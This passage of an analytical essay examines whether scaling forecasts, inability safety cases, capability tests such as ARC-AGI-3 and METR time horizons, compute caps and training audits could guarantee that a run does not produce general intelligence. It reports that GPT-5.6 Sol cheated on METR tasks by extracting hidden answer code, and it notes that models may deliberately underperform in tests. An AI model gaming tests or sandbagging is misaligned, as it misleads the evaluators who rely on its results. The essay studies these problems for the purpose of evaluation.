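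### Jumps that remain after rescoring

Other researchers still find sudden changes when they use smoother scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the correct option is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because a model has to distinguish that option from the others. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability that models give to wrong options. For example, the correct option's probability could rise from 30% to 40% while one wrong option's rises from 25% to 45%. The model would give the correct option a higher probability than before, but it would now choose the wrong one.

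The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes whether Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs show the jumps disappearing. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that training the same kind of model with different random seeds gives results that fall into two clusters, even with a continuous error score. This is a problem for a claim about a pipeline, because a few trial runs will probably miss an ability that appears in only one run in 20.

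Schaeffer and colleagues argue convincingly that scoring rules create many of the reported jumps. This helps a forecaster who knows which smooth quantity to measure and has enough test questions to measure it. But the board cares about whole tasks, because a model that can plan and carry out a 20-step fraud matters more than one that gets 80% of the steps right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

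### Fine-tuning as an early warning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tune small models to look for signs of an ability before it appears. Fine-tuning here means training a model a little further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at an earlier stage of scaling than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues fit a curve to this shift and extend it back to the small number of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will begin to beat chance.

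They tested this on four benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point, and in some cases they worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. A small error in loss can be a very large error in computation. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats takes roughly six times the computation for a model with 3 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and more than a hundred times for a model the size of Chinchilla.

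The method also needs training examples for each ability the engineers want to predict. They could use it to predict that the customs model will soon be able to do algebra, but only if they had thought to include examples of algebra.

### Recent forecasts of task performance

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that linear scaling laws fit closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes predictions of task performance as much noisier than predictions of loss, though it cites work in which accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions.

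*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of publicly available models. The network predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. This is impressive because performance on some tasks levels off or gets worse with scale. But a small forecasting error can become a large one when a task has many steps. If mistakes at each step are independent, a model that gets 95% of steps right completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 97% right completes it 54% of the time.

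After training a model on text, developers now usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a scaling law for mathematical reasoning to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extends it to 72 billion. In two game environments, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses smaller training runs to predict the results of runs with up to a hundred times as much computation. The predictions work better for Elo scores, which rate players relative to one another, than for average reward.

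According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. However, short runs do not reliably reveal the ceiling on that performance. For example, two models might score 60*C*/(*C* + 100) and 95*C*/(*C* + 160) percent after *C* units of reinforcement learning. After 10 units they score 5.5% and 5.6%, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect, but after 1,000 units they score 55% and 82%. This is a serious weakness because a guarantee that an algorithm will not produce general intelligence depends mostly on the ceiling.

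### How well have people forecast AI progress?

Forecasters can also rely on expert judgement instead of curve fitting, but its record is not reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked for predictions of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute cautions that the problem set changes and that scores on later sets may be lower, although the survey question will still resolve to at least 33%.

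A reader pointed out below the post that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, at 95% confidence, so it is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than it appears from the two percentages. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in an earlier tournament also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here, because they lead a board to approve a run it should have stopped.

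These forecasts are about the best system from any developer, so their error rate does not carry over to predictions about the freight company's pipeline. Their errors are still a reason not to rely on expert confidence where the scaling evidence has gaps.

### Would general intelligence arrive gradually?

In case the forecast is wrong, the engineers could test the model regularly during training and stop if it became too capable. This works only if general intelligence develops slowly enough for a test to detect it in time.

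Some writers on alignment forums argue that general intelligence has a sharp threshold. In their view, a system below the threshold relies on learned rules of thumb and needs outside feedback to correct them. A system above it can invent new concepts and build on them, so it can adapt to unfamiliar subjects by itself. They think a weak general system would look much like a strong narrow one from the outside, so training would continue until the difference became obvious, by which time the system might be dangerous.

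They also see a problem with testing for scientific discovery. If researchers train a system on everything known up to some date and ask it for discoveries made soon afterwards, it might succeed just by combining existing ideas. If researchers ask for discoveries made 80 years later, most people would fail too.

Others on the same forums accept that there may be a threshold but do not expect a jump in capability there. They think steady improvements in the breadth of the learned rules would carry a system across the threshold, and that it might be little more capable just above it than just below. Smooth trends in overall performance would then give some warning. They suggest removing all trace of one scientific field from the training data, then checking whether the system can reinvent the field from the problems that originally motivated it.

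The practical disagreement is about how much computation the transition would take compared with the amount used between tests. Many "sudden" rises are slow by this standard. In the table above, success on the 20-step task rises from 1.2% to 36% over a hundredfold increase in computation, so an engineer who tested after every doubling would see about six intermediate results. In a three-week run at constant speed, the last doubling takes ten and a half days, so daily tests would catch any tested ability that needs a doubling to develop.

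Tests during training can still understate what the pipeline can do. Engineers usually reduce the parameter adjustments as a run proceeds. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a copy of the model saved partway through has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was planned to end at that point. Engineers could correct for this by finishing a separate short run from each saved copy. This correction would not help if the tests missed the relevant ability, which is the main worry behind the threshold argument. Evidence from particular tasks makes a gradual arrival of general intelligence more plausible, but nobody has observed that transition.

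### The error rate a guarantee would need

How accurate a forecast has to be depends on how much risk the board will accept. Suppose the board accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run it approves will produce general intelligence, and puts the chance at 1% before seeing a forecast. Then the method's miss rate, which is how often it forecasts "not general" for a run that does produce general intelligence, must be no more than about 1%, because 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. If the board's initial estimate is 10%, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

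A low mean error does not establish a low miss rate. If 65 forecasts are each wrong by one percentage point and another is wrong by 66, the mean error is 1.98 points, about the same as in "Neural Neural Scaling Laws", yet the one bad forecast could be for a run that produces general intelligence. If the errors followed a bell curve with that mean error, the board could achieve a 1% miss rate by approving only runs forecast to score at least six points below the pass mark for general intelligence. But a bell curve is a poor assumption for abilities that appear suddenly.

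The engineers would need to test the method on 299 independent runs that became general, without a single miss, to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most 1%. They do not have those runs. They could instead count each narrower ability that appeared at a larger scale as a case, but Snell and colleagues' main test used only four benchmarks. Correct forecasts about runs that stayed narrow would not help, because a method that always answered "not general" would also get them right.

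The freight company can forecast its run more reliably if others have already completed larger ones. If larger models trained by the same method on similar data all turned out to be narrow, the engineers are estimating within a known range instead of beyond it. Limits on training computation are appealing partly for the same reason. Even then, a smaller model can sometimes do better than a larger one on a particular task, as Hindsight Neglect shows.

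## Testing a finished model for inability

Once the customs model exists, the freight company's engineers can set it tasks and see where it fails, instead of forecasting what it will be able to do. A failed test by itself is weak evidence of inability, because another prompt might have worked. Safety researchers have therefore tried to specify what else a tester must show before concluding that a model can't do something. They call a case for that conclusion an inability argument.

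It is one of several ways to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the inability argument for AI into these steps:

1. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists the ways in which an unrestricted model or its users could cause a catastrophe.
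2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to test and which a model must be able to do if it can carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks need.
5. The model will remain incapable if it learns, or if someone modifies it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with the users and the model.

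Testing directly establishes only the third of the six steps. If the board were 95% sure of each step, and the steps were independent, it could be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

The board can adapt the argument by replacing the catastrophes with an ability that every generally intelligent system needs, such as learning an unfamiliar task from a few attempts. In one way this is easier, because one missing essential ability is enough to show that a model is not general, whereas a red team has to rule out every route to a catastrophe. But learning an unfamiliar task is such a broad ability that it is doubtful any particular proxy can represent it.

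In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example about cyberattacks. They start with the easiest harmful uses, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The proxies for these uses are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, and that the exercises predict real skill. Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, such as that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that their model does badly.

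The argument depends most heavily on elicitation. The strictest standard Goemans and colleagues describe requires testers to keep improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further effort brings little gain. Even this can miss an ability. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model might be able to do a task by a method other than the one in the fine-tuning examples, or might need more varied examples. A model may also deliberately underperform in tests.

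Their remedy is to leave a margin of safety by also testing the model on much easier versions of the task. If it fails those too, a modest improvement in elicitation is unlikely to make it capable of the full version.

### What 300 failures establish

Suppose the engineers settle on a prompt and a scaffold, draw 300 new tasks at random from a large pool, and the customs model fails them all. If its true success rate on the pool were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

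The calculation assumes 300 independent results. If the engineers wrote only 30 tasks and made ten near-copies of each, and the model always did equally well on every copy of a task, they would have 30 independent results. The upper limit would be about 9.5%.

A success rate below 1% can also matter if users can try again. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task. It has a 22% chance of failing all 300 tests, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts at one task has a 99% chance of at least one success. This is a concern for tasks such as breaking into a computer, where the user can easily tell which attempt worked.

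The limit applies only to tasks from the same pool, so 300 failures at board games put no limit on the model's success rate at bookkeeping. It also applies only to the prompt and scaffold the engineers used. Increasing the sample to 30,000 tasks would lower the limit to about 0.01%, but a user with a better scaffold might still succeed 90% of the time. The 95% figure accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for a bad setup, which is often the larger source of error.

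### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large that error can be. This successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. *Schema* (2026), which tests an agent on the benchmark, describes the games as 64 × 64 grids whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official tests, and 55 private games for a competition.

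The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a new game, so the score is not the percentage of games solved. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. An agent that finished every level but took three times as many actions as the baseline would score only about 11%, so a low score does not show that a model cannot solve the games.

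The nonprofit that runs the benchmark published its results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses, the term it uses for the scaffold that connects a model to the test. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra chose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Users can set how much reasoning Astra does, and ARC Prize tested six settings:

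| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would report 17.5% for a model that scores 98.0% when it can keep its reasoning. With 55 games in the set, this gap is far too large to be due to chance.

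OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score rose to 38.3%. The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

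OpenAI became suspicious because Sol could barely play simple puzzle games, even though it had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved an open problem in mathematics. Testers can use this kind of mismatch as a warning, but only for models whose other abilities they already know.

A common interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. For a claim about what Astra cannot do, the relevant score is 99.9%, because anyone who wants to get the most out of the model will let it remember its reasoning.

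Scores on the semi-private games also rose quickly after the benchmark's launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, up from Sol's record of 7.8%. Astra doubled Opus 5's score on the Standard harness less than six months after the launch. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even in games AI could solve.

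### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

General intelligence plausibly also requires the ability to work for a long time without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "50% time horizon". This is how long people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish such tasks in minutes, and it may sometimes succeed at much longer ones. Showing that a model cannot do long tasks requires knowing the length at which it very rarely succeeds, which the 50% horizon does not give.

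For Sol, even the 50% figure was unclear. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

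| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, partly because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

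METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is sensible for measuring whether a model does the work it was given, but risky for claiming that the model is unable to do it. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may still be able to do the task properly, and finding the shortcut may take considerable skill. Counting cheating as success is no better, because getting an answer by cheating doesn't show that the model could work it out. The best response is to fix the tasks and test again.

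METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test did not establish it.

### How much a model can gain after training

ARC-AGI-3 is not an isolated case. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers. It estimates that, for most techniques, achieving the same improvement through extra training would have taken more than five times the original computation, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures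 come from other people's experiments on older models, and they can't safely be multiplied together because gains from different techniques may overlap.

Newer models may improve more after training than older ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that users of reasoning models can often improve performance just by paying for more computation when the model runs. It scores one developer's safety framework 25% for explaining how its assessments account for improvements after training.

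In the largest recent claim, Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with the official score of 30.16%. The company is describing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. A harness can also contain its builder's solution to a particular puzzle. According to Noqta, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness designed for specific public games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

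Success with a harness built for a particular task is poor evidence that the model is general, because people did part of the work. Saving a model's reasoning is a general-purpose aid, because it helps with any long task. A tester who wants to rule out generality should therefore allow every general-purpose aid and check task-specific aids on tasks their builders have never seen.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem, because it can add an ability as well as reveal one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes an already reachable behaviour more likely from training that adds a new one, and finds that either of the main training methods can do both. If the engineers fine-tuned the customs model on a million chess games, it might learn chess from those games. To check, they could train a copy with random starting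 parameters on the same games. If the copy played equally well, the customs model's earlier training had contributed little. The board might still care if an employee could easily add the ability.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it also describes how those abilities were elicited. By this standard, engineers who say "The customs model cannot plan" would also have to say which prompts they tried, which tools and memory the model had, and how much fine-tuning they did.

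### Is a current model already general?

If a current model is already general, the board can no longer assume that general intelligence is far beyond anything engineers have built. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as marking the arrival of AGI. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

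ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most striking evidence, says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Whether Astra is as efficient as a human also depends on the measure. Astra needed fewer actions than people, but its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

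Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different objection, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection is unconvincing for ARC-AGI-3, because the features that raised the score are general ways of managing memory, and OpenAI says it uses them in its ordinary products. The limited range of the games is a much stronger reason for doubt.

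The conclusion depends on which published definition is used. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites this definition alongside Astra's scores of 72.6% on a computer-use test, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on workflow automation. Without human scores on the same tasks, these figures cannot show whether Astra outperforms people, but they do not look like mastery of most paid work.

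Astra easily meets the lowest level defined by Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI", which ChatGPT had already reached in 2023. It may also meet their next level, "Competent AGI", but establishing that would require a broad set of tests comparing it with skilled adults. The standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a model to store new long-term memories. Keeping notes during a game would not meet this requirement, so a model that forgets everything between sessions fails the standard however well it plays.

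At least one other model now performs at Astra's level. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's model scored two points higher than Astra on a broad index of capabilities. Google's model also got the top score on a test of factual recall and hallucination, but that score was only 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

In November 2026, El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he produced with Claude. Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The announcement alone does not establish that the proof is correct, and even a correct proof would show extraordinary ability in one field rather than general intelligence.

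Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot drive in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's answer that the teenager also had 17 years of training. LeCun's example counts against generality only if the definition includes physical tasks, which Morris and colleagues, for instance, leave out.

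So Astra is general by the loosest of these definitions and probably not by the strictest, and the evidence does not settle whether it meets the ones in between. An inability argument against Astra would be weak, because it would have to rely on a few remaining gaps in the model's abilities, and other gaps have closed within months.

### Which inability claims tests can support

Testing works best for specific abilities that are easy to grade and can also be tested with easier tasks. The freight company could test whether its customs model can learn a simple board game from written rules, and then try even simpler games. If the model fails them all after serious attempts to elicit the ability, including fine-tuning on other games, the company's board has good evidence that the model cannot learn games of that kind. Similar failures on simple bookkeeping, scheduling and programming would make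 a strong case that the model is not general. Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments potentially strong when a model falls this far short, and give GPT-2, a weak early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Claims about long projects are much harder to support. A human baseline for 300 eight-hour tasks would take one person 300 working days. Testers therefore tend to have few long tasks, and a model that fails all of them could still have a fairly high success rate. Twenty failures in a row, for example, are compatible with a true success rate of almost 14%. Claims about open-ended research are even harder to support, because graders may disagree about what counts as success.

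Developers already make narrower claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The card treats all three as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, so the company could not have relied on inability in those areas. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that being unable to rely on inability will become normal as models cross more thresholds. Clymer and colleagues think a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

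An inability claim also goes out of date. Only 20 days after the system card, OpenAI published settings that tripled Sol's score on the public games. A claim can last longer if the model falls far short of the ability in question. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it could build on a previous finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks. The new model's estimated time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes.

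The freight company can withdraw the customs model when someone finds a better way to use it, as long as the model stays on the company's own servers. Once the company publishes the parameters, it can no longer do this, so its claim of inability has to allow for every scaffold and fine-tuning method that anyone may invent later. Even if it keeps the model on its own servers, the company should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model or gives it new tools or memory, and whenever similar models elsewhere improve greatly without retraining.

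## Auditing the pipeline and limiting computation

Tests of a finished model come after the company has paid for the training run, and they go out of date. The freight company's board could instead limit the computation used in the run. It would argue that models trained with less than a certain amount do not become generally intelligent, and that its own run stayed below that amount. An auditor can check how much computation the run used, but the general claim about small runs is harder to support because it rests on experience with the methods engineers have used so far.

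The customs model would have a wide margin. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of declarations needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a figure about 2,600 times as large, 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 fell far short of general intelligence by any demanding definition, so a smaller model trained by similar methods on much narrower data very probably would too. This assumes that the engineers start from random parameters. If they fine-tune a published language model instead, nearly all the computation will have taken place before the freight company was involved.

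### Bans and reporting thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a treaty drafted by researchers at MIRI, relies on the same reasoning. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The EU's AI Act uses computation thresholds only to decide which developers have extra duties, not to ban anything.

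| Source | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10²³ FLOP | A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
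| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | Registration with a US agency |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP of training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban |

Of these, MIRI's ban comes closest to an attempt to prevent general intelligence. Its main target is superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues also want to halt progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training, so they limit training computation instead. Their cap is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

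The cap would not exclude general intelligence by the loosest definitions. If training methods became three times as efficient, developers could train a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the cap, and DeepSeek-V3 is more capable than the 2023 chatbot that Morris and colleagues rated "Emerging AGI".

Aguirre's cap would make only systems above it illegal, so it would permit some AGI. *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as a system strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of such a system below the cap would need a government to approve a safety plan before training and a safety case before release.

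The EU's lower threshold treats computation as evidence that a model *is* general. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Commission's guidelines accept that a model above 10²³ FLOP may still be too narrow to count, and give speech transcription as an example. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. Mistakes in a filter are tolerable if a closer look follows, but when a cap is offered as a guarantee, no later check would catch a general model below it.

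Nobody knows where the cap on training computation should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally. Four of them would make training illegal above a specific threshold, and these thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Chip snapshots and training transcripts

Suppose governments agree on a cap and want to know whether companies are keeping to it. Shavit describes a scheme that would work as follows:

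1. Governments track every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the network that the chip is holding, and saves a short fingerprint of the copy.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its settings, its data in order, and intermediate versions of the network.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
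5. The developer produces the transcript that explains each fingerprint. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training and check that the results roughly match.
6. Inspectors compare the transcript with the rules, for example by adding up the computation.

The scheme accounts for what the chips did to show that they were not used for a forbidden run. Inspectors need to find only one chip from each forbidden run, so large runs are much easier to catch. If a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, checking 60 of them a year gives a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run the size of Chinchilla's, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would have to check 13,300 chips a year for the same chance. These figures apply to runs that use at least twice the limit, because a chip is unlikely to save a fingerprint just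 after a run passes the limit.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

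The number of inspections is inversely proportional to the cap, so enforcing MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would take about 2,300 inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If those were as fast as the chips in Shavit's estimate, the number of inspectors would double again to about 4,700. Governments could afford that, but the operation would be far larger than Shavit had in mind.

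The transcripts are the weakest part of the scheme. A developer might invent a false transcript that fits the fingerprint. The available checks are rules of thumb, and researchers have already defeated an early version. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no simple way to tell that work apart from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the assurance would cover only the rest.

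### Checking the data

The board cares about the training data as well as the amount of computation, because varied data seem to make a network more likely to become a general learner. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) look for ways a developer could show an outsider which data a network was trained on.

One method relies on networks temporarily overfitting to their most recent training data. If the freight company's transcript lists a batch of 500 declarations just before an intermediate version of the network, that version should predict those 500 unusually well. If the engineers had instead been training on chess games at that point, this effect would be missing. In another method, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it cannot later search for one that makes a false account fit. In experiments, these checks caught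 a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on earlier schemes.

An auditor could use such methods to confirm that the customs model learned from customs declarations and not from a copy of the web, which would be useful evidence that the model is narrow. But the auditor would still need a reason to think that this data, with this much computation, cannot produce a general learner, and there is no theorem that provides such a reason.

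### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Rerunning parts of the training requires the developer to bring its data and network to a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it certifies cryptographically that a computation took place as stated without revealing the private data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the data and parameters without disclosing them. It then converts the whole computation into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them.

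Checking such a proof takes seconds at most in many systems, but producing one is extremely slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long, often random, and each step depends on the last. The largest models with proofs of actual training steps have 13 billion parameters, and the proofs cover only a light form of fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of a method that leaves the original network fixed and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one such step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

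If the same overhead applied to the freight company's three-week run, the proof would take about 58 years on the same hardware. Full training would probably be worse, because every parameter changes at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Memory is another obstacle. In a test by Xia and colleagues, one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, but it ran on an 80-gigabyte card.

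### What a run was and what it produced

Even if a proof of training took no time or resources, it would establish only that the declared code, applied to the declared data, produced this network. The proof would be just as valid if the network were generally intelligent, since what the network can do would have to be proved separately.

Liang and colleagues consider full proofs of training impractical for large language models, so they prove the finished network's test score instead. The developer commits to the network, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score the network gets. The computation this takes does not depend on how long training lasted. For the main operations in a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes 131 seconds on a 512-token input, and the auditor can check it in under half a second.

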